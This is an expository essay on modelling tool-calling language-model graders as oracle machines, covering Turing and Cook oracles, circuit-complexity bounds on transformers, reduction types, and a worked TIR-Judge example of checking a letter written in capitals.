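# Tool-calling language model graders as oracle machines

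## What a tool-calling grader is and what an oracle machine is

A grader is a language model that judges whether a piece of work meets a stated requirement. The work may be an essay, a program, a mathematical proof or a log of what another AI system did. The requirement may be one sentence or a marking scheme of several pages. Some graders can also call tools, which means that before giving a verdict they send text to a program outside the model, such as a code interpreter, and read the text that comes back. Logicians have had a model of this kind of arrangement, called an oracle machine, since 1939. An oracle machine can send questions to a black box. Asking a question counts as part of the machine's computation, but the black box's work in answering it does not.

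### Graders and their tools

Most researchers call a grader a large language model (LLM) judge. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines it as a function that takes one or more samples and an evaluation context and returns an evaluation outcome. People use these judges to evaluate other models' outputs, items of data, the actions of autonomous agents and chains of reasoning. Developers rely on this checking to catch faults early. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes teams without good evaluations as stuck in a loop, where they notice problems only in live use and fixing one failure creates others.

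The basic reason for giving graders tools is that a language model on its own has to predict what a program would print, while an interpreter runs the program. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) uses plain prompts to get a model to use tools. One prompt tells the model to act as a coding expert assessing a student's code, to write and run its own code, and to think of unit tests (small checks on single functions). Another tells it to act as a mathematics tutor who runs code to validate an answer. The model then receives the tool outputs along with the two texts under comparison and picks the better text. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a judge, TIR-Judge, to combine reasoning with code execution, whereas most earlier systems had added the tool only after training.

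A grader can call different tools for different checks. A code interpreter runs whatever program the grader writes. If a student answers that the primes below 1,000 add up to 76,127, the grader can check the sum with a few lines of code. A test suite is a stored set of inputs with the outputs that a correct program should return. For a function that removes repeats from a list and keeps the order, one test might supply 3, 1, 3, 2 and expect 3, 1, 2. A function that also sorts the list would return 1, 2, 3 and fail. A computer algebra system manipulates formulas exactly. To check that x ln x − x is an antiderivative of ln x, the grader can use the system to differentiate x ln x − x, subtract ln x and simplify, which gives 0.

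A proof assistant, such as the widely used Lean, checks a formal proof step by step against fixed rules of logic. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the conjecture that P ≠ NP, both with Lean versions. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, considers the Lean versions a certificate of correctness well beyond what a journal would normally demand.

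### Turing's oracle and Cook's query machine

A Turing machine is an idealized computer that follows a finite table of rules to move along a tape, reading and rewriting its symbols. In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, Turing (1939) asked what such a machine could do with outside help. He supposed that it had some means of solving every "number-theoretic" problem, his name for questions of the form "does this simple function on the whole numbers take the value zero infinitely often?" The Riemann hypothesis is one of them. He called the means "a kind of oracle" and specified only that it "cannot be a machine".

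The oracle determines only the move that follows a special internal configuration, o. The machine's table fixes every other move. When the machine enters o, the marked symbols on its tape spell out a formula. If the formula has the property in question, the machine goes next into configuration p, and if not, into configuration t. So the machine supplies a text, gets back one bit, and then follows its table again.

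Turing proved that even with the oracle, no machine can decide, for every machine with the oracle, whether it will go on printing 0s and 1s forever. He used the same diagonal argument as for ordinary machines. If a machine could decide this, one could use it to build another machine that contradicts its own output. Whatever the oracle, there is therefore a definite limit to what machines using it can decide, and one can ask where that limit lies.

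Three decades later, Cook's *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (1971) added a time limit to the arrangement. His query machine is a Turing machine with an extra query tape and three special states called query, yes and no. The oracle is any fixed set T of strings. The machine writes a string u on the query tape and enters the query state, and its next state is yes if u is in T and no otherwise. Cook calls a set S P-reducible to T if there is a query machine M and a polynomial Q such that, for every input w of length |w|, M with oracle T halts within Q(|w|) steps and accepts exactly when w is in S.

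The oracle answers a query in one step, however hard T is, but the machine takes one step to write each symbol of the query. A machine limited to Q(n) steps can therefore send at most Q(n) queries, with a total length of at most Q(n) symbols. For a grader, running a test suite counts as one step whether it takes a second or all night, and writing each token of the call also counts as one step.

Recent work on language models has extended the definition in several ways. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), the oracle stands for human judgment, search results or the output of an online service, and its answers are random, so the same query sent twice may return different bits. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) treats a model's tool as an oracle that accepts commands such as "read", "write" and "move left" and returns observations. This oracle keeps a memory between calls, unlike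 Cook's fixed set T. *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (2026) has an ordinary machine query an AI model as its oracle, whereas in a tool-calling grader the neural network makes the queries.

### P, NP, certificates and complete problems

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an ordinary machine can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n. Checking whether a list is in alphabetical order is in P, since it takes only one pass through the list, comparing each item with the next.

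NP is the class of problems in which every yes-instance has a certificate of polynomial length that a polynomial-time machine can check. That is, x is a yes-instance exactly when some certificate y exists with |y| ≤ |x|^k and R(x, y) true, where k is fixed and R is a relation in P. One of Cook's examples is the subgraph problem, which is to decide whether one network sits inside another. Finding the small network may take a long search, but given a list that matches each of its points to a different point in the large one, a checker only has to go through the links. Nobody knows of an equally short proof, in general, that the small network is absent. Similarly, graders often find that a counterexample to a claim is quick to check, while the statement that no counterexample exists may not be.

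A reduction turns instances of one problem into instances of another with the same answer. Cook's paper contains a small one about tautologies, formulas that are true however one sets their variables. Take the formula

(a and b and c and d) or R,

where R is the rest of it, and bring in a new variable p:

(p and c and d) or (not p and a and b) or R.

Wherever R is false, the old formula needs a, b, c and d all true. The new one needs c and d when p is true, and a and b when p is false. A tautology must be true for both values of p, so either both formulas are tautologies or neither is. The longest bracket now has three terms instead of four. Repeating the step brings every bracket down to at most three terms, so a program that can handle only short brackets can be used to decide formulas with long ones too. In this way, a weak machine can use a strong tool to solve problems it couldn't solve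 alone, provided it can do the rewriting. Cook's query machines can do more than rewrite, since they can send many queries and use the answers in any way, including turning a no into a yes.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every problem in the class reduces to it. Cook proved that satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some setting of the variables makes a formula true, is complete for NP. Given a machine that solves an NP problem by guessing (the guesses serve as the certificate) and an input w, we can write a formula A(w) in polynomial time. It has one variable for each statement of the form "square s holds symbol i at step t", and further variables for the machine's state and the position of its head. Its clauses require that the tape starts with w, that every step obeys the machine's table, and that the machine accepts at some point. A(w) is therefore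 satisfiable exactly when some run of the machine accepts w. Cook stated the result for tautologies, so in his version we query whether "not A(w)" is a tautology and reverse the answer.

A tool that solves a complete problem can therefore be used to solve every problem in the class. Whether such a tool would add anything to a polynomial-time machine depends on whether P and NP differ, because if they were equal the machine could do the work itself. The question was still open in late November 2026, when Aaronson put his confidence that they differ at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (the conjecture that satisfiability takes exponential time), then raised it by a point because of the proof of VP ≠ VNP. Four days later, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported only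 rumours of anything stronger.

### One pass through a transformer

The neural part of the grader, without its tools, is the base machine in the oracle-machine model. In nearly every current system it is a transformer, a network that turns each of n input tokens (words or pieces of words) into a vector of numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step computes a weighted average of vectors from other positions for every position, and a small network then processes each position separately. Each layer processes all positions in parallel, and the number of layers does not depend on the input's length.

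A Boolean circuit has much the same shape. It consists of gates wired together without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) argues that this similarity makes circuits a better fit for transformers than the older classification of grammars and automata, which suits machines that process a string step by step.

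The relevant class is TC0. A problem is in TC0 if a family of circuits, one for each input length, solves it with constant depth, polynomial size, and only NOT, AND, OR and MAJORITY gates. Every gate except NOT can take any number of inputs, and a majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. A simple procedure must also be able to generate the circuit for each length. Deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s takes a single majority gate. Without majority gates the class is AC0, which provably does not contain this problem. Simulating a transformer requires majority gates because attention averages n numbers, and averaging involves counting. TC0 is contained in P, and as of August 2026 Kolaitis and Sengupta listed whether the two are equal as an open question. Most theorists expect that they differ and that TC0 excludes tasks such as evaluating a deeply nested logical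 formula or deciding whether a path connects two points of a network.

Three facts tie transformers to these classes, each under its own idealizations.

A transformer of fixed depth, run once, solves only problems in TC0. The proof builds a small circuit for each operation inside a layer and joins them together. Since the number of layers is constant, so is the total depth. The result assumes that the network computes with a number of bits proportional to log n. With a constant number of bits, the class shrinks to AC0. If the network could handle arbitrary real numbers, the class could be much larger, but few researchers consider that realistic.

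*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that transformers solve exactly the problems in TC0 when the input is followed by polynomially many blank tokens, meaning n^k blanks for an input of length n and some fixed k. The blanks carry no information, but they give the network room to store partial results. Every problem in TC0 corresponds to a logical formula built with the quantifiers "all positions", "some position" and "most pairs of positions". If the formula has k variables, there are n^k ways to assign positions to them, and each blank token holds the truth values for one assignment. Successive layers then evaluate the formula from the inside out. Because k depends on the problem, no single value of k covers all of TC0. The proof also assumes an idealized form of attention that puts all its weight on the highest-scoring positions, split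 equally if they tie, whereas a real transformer puts some weight on every position. A real transformer can approximate this at any given length, but the approximation breaks down as inputs grow. The proof also slightly changes how each layer normalizes its input.

Transformers that write a chain of thought of polynomial length can solve exactly the problems in P. A chain of thought is text that a model writes for itself before answering. The network can process blanks all at once, but each token in a chain of thought depends on the ones before it, so generating them supplies the sequential steps that a single pass lacks. Kolaitis and Sengupta credit the result to earlier work by Merrill and Sabharwal. In the proof, the tokens record the run of a Turing machine. To find the symbol under the head, the transformer adds up all past head movements to get the current position, finds the latest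 step at which the head was there, and reads off what the machine wrote. The result again assumes log n bits of precision and attention that goes only to the top-scoring positions. The length matters because a chain of about log n tokens leaves the model inside TC0.

The upper limits in these results apply to every transformer that meets the assumptions, however it was trained. The matching lower limits are less informative about an actual grader, because they show only that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them. All three results also concern inputs of unlimited length. Real models have a maximum input size, and for inputs below any fixed size, a large enough lookup table solves every problem. The classes therefore describe how difficulty grows with input length, and they cannot predict whether a particular model will judge a particular two-page proof correctly.

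### Wrong verdicts

A grader makes a false accept when it passes work that does not meet the requirement, and a false reject when it fails work that does. The false accept rate is the share of wrong work that passes, and the false reject rate is the share of correct work that fails. Suppose a grader sees 100 solutions, of which 80 are correct, and it passes 5 of the 20 wrong ones and fails 8 of the 80 correct ones. Its false accept rate is 25% and its false reject rate is 10%. Someone who looks only at the 77 solutions that passed will find that about 6% are wrong, and may think the grader is much stricter than it is. Both rates also have to account for repeated runs. A transformer's calculation is deterministic, but most systems pick each output token partly at random, so the same grader can pass a piece of work on one run and fail it on another.

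Treating the grader as an oracle machine means asking which work moves into the tool, which stays with the network, and where such mistakes enter. For the function that removes repeats from a list, the test suite runs the code on the stored inputs. The network still has to decide whether those tests express the requirement, and whether the code is readable if the requirement includes that. An error can enter even when the tool works correctly. If every test input is already in ascending order, such as 1, 1, 2, 3, the version that also sorts the list returns the expected output and passes. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, sees the same danger with proof assistants. He worries less about bugs in Lean than about people coding a theorem into it incorrectly, in which case Lean may verify a different theorem from the one they intended.

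## Writing a grader down as an oracle machine

A description of a real grader as an oracle machine must specify the property being judged, the base machine, the tool, the queries and answers that may pass between the machine and the tool, the number and order of the queries, and the rule that turns the record of a run into a verdict. The example here comes from *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, the TIR-Judge paper. A user asks for a letter to a friend who recently moved away, written in English and in all capitals, with the letter O appearing at least 40 times. The judge has to pick which of two candidate responses, A and B, follows the instruction better.

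### The property and the base machine

The property is a question about the requirement and the work, and its right answer does not depend on the grader. "Letter A contains at least 40 Os and no lower-case letters" is such a property. "Letter A is warm" becomes such a property only when someone specifies whose opinion counts. *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* keeps its measure of quality outside the machine for the same reason, and lists four ways to supply it: a program that checks against known answers, a weighted rubric, a language model as judge, or human annotation.

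The format of the verdict also affects the property. TIR-Judge can score a single response from 1 to 10, choose between two, or pick the best of several. A score becomes a yes-or-no answer only once someone sets a cut-off. A choice between two letters doesn't show whether the winner meets the requirement, since one would win even if both had only 30 Os.

The base machine can be any of the three from the previous section: a single pass, a single pass with blank padding tokens, or a chain of thought. A judge that outputs a score straight away makes a single pass, while TIR-Judge writes out its reasoning first. A chain of thought also needs a stopping rule. Kolaitis and Sengupta define models in which the input length determines the number of intermediate tokens. To simulate every Turing machine, a transformer must instead run until it generates a special accepting token, which may never happen.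 Graders with a token limit fit the fixed-length version better.

One must also decide whether the same weights have to work for inputs of every length. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, point out that many results on chains of thought, including Merrill and Sabharwal's, construct a different transformer for each maximum length, whereas people use a single network. For a single network with L layers, they prove that changing one token anywhere before the last position of an n-token input moves the output by at most

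C · (ln n)^(L−1) / n,

where C depends only on the network. As n grows, this bound shrinks towards zero. Whether a text is all in capitals can depend on a single character. So no fixed transformer, even with a chain of thought, can answer this correctly at every length and still keep a fixed margin between its chosen token and the runner-up. The proof covers ordinary attention, not the idealized kind that picks out only the top-scoring positions. Since C may be large, the bound also tells us little about a letter of a few hundred words.

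### The tool, its memory and its interface

Many tools remember earlier calls. If a grader writes to a file, a later command that reads the file returns something different. *To Infinity and Beyond* writes the tool's memory after t commands as M_t and defines the tool as a function O_{M_t} from command texts to observation texts. Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?*, put the answer and the change of memory into one function:

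Step(m, d) = (m′, r).

Here m is the memory before the call, d the command, m′ the memory afterwards and r the observation. In one of their examples, the memory is a single bit. The command "query" returns the bit and leaves it unchanged, while "flip" reverses it and returns "ok". An interpreter that keeps its variables from call to call has the same form with a much larger memory. According to TIR-Judge's prompt, each program is independent, so the interpreter has no memory and is just a function I from programs to outputs.

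The starting memory M_0 may depend on the input. For example, the developers could load the two letters into the interpreter beforehand, or they could leave the judge to copy them into its program. If the judge copies them, it may drop a line and get a wrong count even though the interpreter works correctly.

Zubić and colleagues warn that the starting memory can also hide most of the work. If any function of the input may set it, even a one-bit memory can hold the answer to any yes-or-no question, including an undecidable one, and the tool only has to read it out. The same problem arises if Step may be any function of an arbitrarily long command. The description therefore has to include whatever prepared the memory. For example, when developers store a reference solution in the tool, much of the difficulty was in writing that solution, and comparing an answer with it may be trivial.

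The interface is the set of permitted commands and observations. An interpreter accepts any program, while a test suite may accept only the code under test. One tool in the *To Infinity and Beyond* experiments has a "find" command that returns every occurrence of a pattern in the text so far. Another tool moves a pointer through the input and the model's thoughts and outputs, but not its earlier commands or the observations.

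The grader may see an edited version of the tool's output. During TIR-Judge's training, for example, the system cut error messages to their last line to save space. The description also has to cover commands that fail. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) adopts the convention that a command that cannot run changes nothing. Real interpreters often behave differently. If a program crashes halfway, its earlier lines have already run, and any files it changed stay changed.

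### The transcript and the verdict

The transcript is the record of everything the grader and the tool have written so far. Let x be the input, meaning the requirement and the work, and let s_k be the transcript after k rounds, with s_0 empty. Each round of a judge J that writes code then has three steps:

(r_k, c_k) ~ J(x ⊕ s_{k−1})

(M_k, o_k) = Step(M_{k−1}, c_k)

s_k = s_{k−1} ⊕ r_k ⊕ c_k ⊕ o_k

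The judge reads the input and the transcript, then generates reasoning r_k and code c_k. The tool runs the code, updates its memory and returns the output o_k. The system then appends all three texts to the transcript. The sign ⊕ joins texts, and ~ means that the judge samples its text from a distribution. After the last round, T, the judge generates its verdict a ~ J(x ⊕ s_T). The TIR-Judge paper uses o_k = I(c_k) instead of the second line, because its interpreter has no memory.

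If the tool is deterministic, all the randomness comes from the judge. Two runs on the same work may still get different answers from the tool, because the judge may write different programs.

The last choice is how to derive a verdict from the transcript. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, markers separate thoughts, commands and observations from the final output, and only the final output counts. Under this rule, a grader can pass the work even after a test it ran has failed. Developers can prevent this by computing the verdict from the observations, for instance by failing any program that fails a test, but then the network cannot correct for a faulty test. The rule also has to cover runs without a verdict. In the TIR-Judge experiments, Gemini-2.5-Flash sometimes called the tool so often that it reached the turn limit and did not finish properly. Developers can count such a run as a fail or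 as inconclusive, and the choice changes the error rates.

### One call, parallel calls and sequential calls

Complexity theory has a type of reduction for each pattern of calls. Let L be the set of inputs that have the property, and Y the set of queries for which the tool returns yes.

A many-one reduction is a function f such that x is in L exactly when f(x) is in Y. It corresponds to a grader that sends one query and repeats the answer as its verdict. Cook's trick for shortening the brackets of a formula is a many-one reduction. Asking whether a formula's negation is a tautology and then reversing the answer is not, because a many-one reduction cannot change the answer.

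A truth-table reduction corresponds to parallel calls. *Separation of NP-completeness Notions* (Pavan and Selman, 2001) defines it by two polynomial-time functions. The generator g writes a list of queries q_1, …, q_k from x alone. The evaluator h takes x and the k answers, and outputs 1 exactly when x is in L. Suppose a grader runs twelve tests and passes any program that succeeds on at least eleven. Then g writes the twelve tests, and h counts the successes and outputs 1 if there are at least eleven.

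A Turing reduction allows sequential calls, or adaptive queries, in which the kth query may depend on the answers to the previous k − 1 (Hemaspaandra and Thakur, 2006, *Query-Monotonic Turing Reductions*). Cook's query machines work this way, and so does a grader that has to list the files in a folder before it can open the right one. Hemaspaandra and Thakur describe further limits with a set ρ of permitted sequences (x, q_1, …, q_k). The training reward for TIR-Judge allows at most three calls. If that limit were a strict rule, ρ would be the set of all sequences with k ≤ 3.

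Every many-one reduction is also a truth-table reduction, and every truth-table reduction is also a Turing reduction. Ladner, Lynch and Selman proved in 1975 that neither converse holds. Pavan and Selman give an example within NP that shows why it can matter whether calls are sequential or parallel. For each length n there is a secret string that is easy to recognise but hard to find. The tool can check whether a given string comes before the secret in dictionary order. It can also check whether a given formula is satisfiable, but it always returns no unless the query contains the secret. A machine making sequential calls can find the secret by binary search and then include it in a query about its formula, whereas a machine making parallel calls has to write that query before it has found the secret. Pavan and Selman prove that sequential calls to this tool are enough to solve every problem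 in NP and parallel calls are not, provided that sufficiently hard secrets exist. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because any such difference within NP would imply that P and NP differ.

Parallel calls can always replace sequential ones if there are enough of them. With yes-or-no answers, the first query is fixed, the second has two possible versions, the third has four, and so on, which makes 2^k − 1 possible queries for k calls. A machine can work out all of them beforehand and send them together. For about log n calls, that number is only polynomial in n, as *Oracle complexity classes and local measurements on physical Hamiltonians* (2019) explains. The number grows much faster when the tool returns text. If each answer can be any whole number from 1 to 1,000, three sequential calls have 1 + 1,000 + 1,000,000 possible queries. The method assumes that the tool has no memory and always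 gives the same answer to the same query.

When the tool answers NP questions, the conversion also works in reverse, and *Quantum Bounded Query Complexity* gives the exact numbers: k sequential queries can replace 2^k − 1 parallel ones. *Hausdorff Reductions and the Exponential Hierarchies* (Malizia, 2024) traces the idea behind such results to a theorem of Hausdorff's. One replaces the parallel queries with a chain of questions in which a yes to any question implies a yes to all the earlier ones. The verdict then depends only on whether the position of the last yes is odd or even, and binary search finds that position.

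A grader can use the same search on a proof. Suppose the proof has 1,023 lines, the marks depend on where the first mistake is, and the tool only answers "are the first z lines correct?" Ten sequential queries always find the mistake, because each one halves the remaining possibilities. If the grader had to send its queries in parallel, it would need all 1,023. But if the tool also accepted questions about the binary digits of the number of lines before the first mistake, ten parallel queries would be enough. The advantage of sequential calls therefore depends on which queries the tool accepts. A real proof assistant may report the first bad line in one call.

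### The letter in capitals

For the two letters, TIR-Judge-Zero 8B, one of the trained judges, first writes that it will check whether both texts are in capitals and count the Os. It then writes a program, shown here with shorter names and without the text labels in its output:

```
count_a = A.count("O")
count_b = B.count("O")
caps_a = (A == A.upper())
caps_b = (B == B.upper())
print(count_a, caps_a)
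print(count_b, caps_b)
```

The interpreter returns

```
58 True
60 False
```

and the judge picks A. In the notation above, T = 1, r_1 is the plan, c_1 the program, o_1 the two lines of output, and the verdict a is "A".

The paper prints this next to a judgment by Qwen3-8B, the model the trained judge started from, which worked without tools. Qwen3-8B counts the Os in each letter phrase by phrase and adds them up. It finds one O in "MY DEAREST FRIEND", which has none. Its printed counts for letter A add up to 26, but it gives the total as 23. It also marks letter B as all in capitals, although B contains words in lower case. It picks B for having more Os, although its own totals are 20 for B and 23 for A.

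| Step | TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | Where TIR-Judge's answer comes from | Qwen3-8B, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which checks to run | Capitals, number of Os | Network | Language, capitals, number of Os |
| Os in A | 58 | Interpreter | 23 |
| Os in B | 60 | Interpreter | 20 |
| A all in capitals? | Yes | Interpreter | Yes |
| B all in capitals? | No | Interpreter | Yes |
| At least 40 Os? | Not stated; true of both | Network | No for both |
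| Verdict | A | Network | B |

The interpreter supplies two counts and two truth values, and everything else comes from the network. The program does not contain the number 40, so the network has to compare the counts with it. The network also set the program to count only capital Os and to test for capitals by comparing each text with its upper-case version, a test that a page of digits would pass. The program does not check that the texts are in English or that they are letters to a friend who has moved away.

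The judge makes only one call, but the program answers several separate questions and the network combines the answers, so this is a truth-table reduction. If the program had also compared the counts with 40 and printed "A" or "B", the network would only have had to copy the result, as in a many-one reduction. The interpreter would then have done more of the judging, but the network would still have written the rule.

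TIR-Judge-Zero 8B had further training as well as the tool, so the tool isn't the only difference between the two judges. The interpreter removed the mistakes in the counts and the sum, and the failure to notice lower-case words, but a single case chosen as an illustration can't show how often a tool helps.

### When an ordinary program queries the model

The roles can also be reversed, with an ordinary program in control and the language model as its oracle. *AI-Oracle Machines for Intelligent Computing* (Wang, 2024) introduced this as the AI-oracle machine, an oracle Turing machine whose oracle is a set of AI models. An earlier version allowed only a language model as the oracle. For the letters, such a program would count the Os and test for capitals itself, then ask a model only whether the text reads like a letter to a friend who has moved away. The programmer would decide in advance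 which checks go to the model, whereas TIR-Judge makes that choice separately for each piece of work.

Treating the grader as the oracle machine helps us divide up a judgment and trace its errors. The alternative, treating the language model as the oracle, is mainly useful for studying cost. *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* counts each call as one step of the program and assigns a separate cost to the tokens that go in and out. A task's token complexity is the lowest expected cost at which some program reaches a given average quality.

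Its example is an application that makes a million calls a day, each with 500 input tokens at $0.003 per thousand and 200 output tokens at $0.012 per thousand. The inputs cost $1,500 a day and the outputs $2,400, so halving the length of the responses saves more than halving that of the queries. The paper also warns that asking the same question ten times may give ten correlated answers, in which case a majority vote removes fewer errors than one might expect.

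Many evaluation systems combine both arrangements, with an ordinary script sending each piece of work to a grader that calls its own tools. Relative to the script, the grader is what Wang calls an agentic oracle, one that pursues a goal by itself or has access to an environment such as a set of files. The script receives only the final response, so two calls that look equally long from outside may involve very different amounts of work. One may have led to a quick lookup and the other to a long series of tests and repairs.

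An agentic oracle may also have a hidden state that lasts from one call to the next. If a grader keeps notes on the essays it has already marked, or leaves files in its sandbox, the same essay can have a different chance of passing each time it is graded. To keep this chance fixed, the system has to reset the grader's notes and the tool's memory M_0 before each piece of work.

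## Working out how much power the tool adds

A grader can decide, with one call, any property that its network can rewrite as a problem the tool solves. The power a tool adds therefore depends on which problems it solves and which rewritings the network can do by itself.

### The reduction argument

The argument comes from a lemma in Merrill and Sabharwal's paper on padding. Let L be a problem that is complete for a class C under some kind of reduction. If a family of transformers can solve L and compute every reduction of that kind, it can solve every problem in C. For any problem L′ in C, there is a reduction f such that w is in L′ exactly when f(w) is in L. The proof stacks two transformers so that the lower layers compute f(w) and the upper layers decide whether f(w) is in L.

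A transformer produces one output per position, so it needs its own definition of computing f. Under Merrill and Sabharwal's definition, a transformer computes f if it outputs the ith symbol of f(w) when given w and a number i. The length of f(w) must also be polynomial in the length of w. In the proof, each symbol has its own block of blank tokens, and the transformer computes all the symbols in parallel.

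For a grader, the tool replaces the upper layers. This gives the central result:

If the tool solves a problem that is complete for C under a given kind of reduction, and the base machine can compute every reduction of that kind, then the grader can decide every problem in C with one query.

The grader computes f(w) from its input w, sends it to the tool, and returns the tool's yes or no as its verdict, which makes this a many-one reduction. The tool doesn't have to be a transformer, so the language L that it decides can be as hard as we like.

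A padded single pass can solve every problem in TC0, so it can compute any reduction in which finding each output symbol is a TC0 problem. Many familiar complete problems stay complete under reductions this simple. One example is Cook's reduction, which turns an input w into a formula A(w). Most clauses of A(w) describe the machine's table and depend only on the length of w, while the clauses for the start of the tape copy w symbol by symbol. To find one symbol of A(w), the network does some arithmetic on that symbol's position and looks up at most one symbol of w. With a satisfiability (SAT) solver as its tool, a padded single pass can therefore decide every problem in NP.

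Real graders complicate this because they generate a query one token at a time, and each token can depend on the ones before it. A long query can therefore also serve as a chain of thought, as when a model works through a calculation in its program's comments before writing the line that uses the result. To isolate the tool's contribution, we have to require each symbol of the query to depend only on the input and the symbol's position, as Merrill and Sabharwal's definition does. Otherwise, part of the gain comes from writing the query.

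### A fixed program and a copy of the input

With a code interpreter, the reduction is almost trivial. Take any property in P and a program p that decides it. The query is the text of p followed by the work w as data:

f(w) = p ⊕ w

The ith symbol of the query is the ith symbol of p if i ≤ |p|, and symbol i − |p| of w otherwise. Formally, the network only has to store p in its weights and copy symbols.

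Quotation marks make the copying slightly harder. If each quotation mark in the work needs a backslash in front of it, each backslash moves every later symbol one place to the right, so the network has to count the quotation marks before each position. Counting is in TC0, so a padded single pass can still do it. If the developers load the work into the interpreter beforehand, the network doesn't have to copy anything.

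What the grader can decide depends on how long the interpreter may run. If the interpreter stops each program after a polynomial number of steps, the grader can decide the problems in P. With no time limit, it can decide every property that any program can decide, because the oracle model counts a call of any length as one step. It still can't decide whether an arbitrary program halts, since no program can.

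The argument starts with p already written. For a grader that always checks the same property, such as whether a timetable puts two classes in one room at the same time, a developer can write p once. A general-purpose grader receives the requirement as part of its input and needs a different program for each one. Its query is no longer a fixed text plus a copy, and the theorem doesn't show how to find the right program. A SAT solver has the same limitation, because Cook's construction starts from a machine that checks certificates, and someone must first work out what a certificate for the property looks like. For a requirement such as "the essay answers the question", nobody has a program that is known to be right, and the interpreter will run whatever the grader sends without checking that it tests the requirement.

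### Tools that add no new problems

A multiplier adds no power to a padded single pass if the number of calls is fixed. Multiplying two n-digit numbers is in TC0, so the tool is equivalent to a constant-depth circuit. Each pass of the network is also equivalent to one. When these circuits are joined end to end, their depths add. If a pass has depth 40 and the multiplier has depth 5, three rounds and a final pass have depth 3 × (40 + 5) + 40 = 175, however long the input is. The grader is therefore still in TC0. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) uses a similar lemma, that a TC0 circuit followed by AC0 post-processing is still a TC0 circuit.

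The argument fails if the number of rounds grows with the input, because the depth then grows too. But the extra power need not come from the multiplier, since a model that keeps writing new text after reading earlier text is already using a chain of thought.

How much power a tool adds also depends on the network's numerical precision. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) compares many versions of the padded transformer and finds that precision and depth determine which class of problems it can solve. Once the network has enough bits per position to tell the positions apart, its width and type of attention make no difference. If the precision stays constant as the input grows, a padded transformer solves exactly the problems in AC0, which doesn't include majority. A tool that only counts would therefore let such a network solve new problems.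 The result also covers ordinary attention, which the earlier padding theorem did not, but it allows a simple procedure to set new weights for each input length. It remains unclear whether a network with ordinary attention can do as much with the same weights for every length.

A polynomial-time interpreter doesn't let a model with a polynomial chain of thought solve any new problems, because the model can already solve everything in P and could write out the interpreter's run itself. Making polynomially many calls doesn't change this, as long as each call's time limit is a polynomial in the length of the original input, because the total time is still polynomial. Otherwise, if the tool keeps its memory between calls and each call can double what is stored, n calls can produce a file of length 2^n.

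The interpreter can still save a lot of time. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine with t tokens, and that a Turing machine can simulate a transformer generating t tokens from an input of length n in about t² + n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The paper adds that running a large transformer a polynomial number of times is probably impractical. An ordinary processor runs a billion simple instructions in a second or less. Even if the model needed only one token per instruction, writing them out would cost $12,000 at $0.012 per thousand tokens.

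The tool can also make the model much more reliable. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tests two reasoning models, Qwen3-Thinking 4B and 30B, on long symbolic calculations. The models first had code execution at depth 31. At depth 32 they kept the history of their work but could no longer run code, and they chose the correct next step in 0 to 0.4% of trials, no better than the 1 in 220 expected from guessing. Extra attempts did not help. The theory does not rule out such calculations for suitably trained models of this kind, because they write chains of thought. The 30B model often used fewer tokens with the tool. The largest increase in average token use at depth 31 was about 35%, for 4B models that needed several calls.

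Unlike a polynomial-time interpreter, a SAT solver solves an NP-complete problem. Unless P equals NP, it lets even a model with a polynomial-length chain of thought solve problems that the model could not solve alone. This assumes an ideal solver that always answers, but a real one may run out of time on a hard formula.

### Finite tools and an unbounded tape

A transformer can look back at all its earlier text, so its working memory grows as it writes. Recurrent models read one token at a time and carry forward a state of fixed size. Zubić and colleagues study what tools add to these models. A model with b bits of state has at most 2^b states, which makes it a finite-state machine. It can keep track of whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, but it can't compare two strings of arbitrary length.

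A tool does not expand the set of problems that models can solve if it has a finite memory and finite sets of commands and answers, and if it sets its starting memory only by reading the input symbol by symbol, as a finite-state machine would. This is because a larger model can simulate the original model and the tool together. Each state of the larger model is a pair (s, m), where s is a state of the original model and m is a memory state of the tool. When the original model would send a command d, the larger model looks up the tool's next memory state and answer, Step(m, d) = (m′, r), in a fixed table. It then moves to (s′, m′), where s′ is the state that the original model would enter after reading r. When the original model would output a token, the larger model outputs the same token. The larger model therefore gives the same output as the original model with its tool on every input.

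This product construction multiplies the number of states by |M|, so the model needs about log₂|M| extra bits of state, or about 6 for a tool with 64 memory states. Every physical computer has finite memory, so in principle the construction also covers a real interpreter that receives its programs one character at a time. But for an interpreter with 16 gigabytes of memory, the model would need 128 billion extra bits. The tool therefore does something that no actual recurrent model could do alone, even though it leaves the class of solvable problems unchanged.

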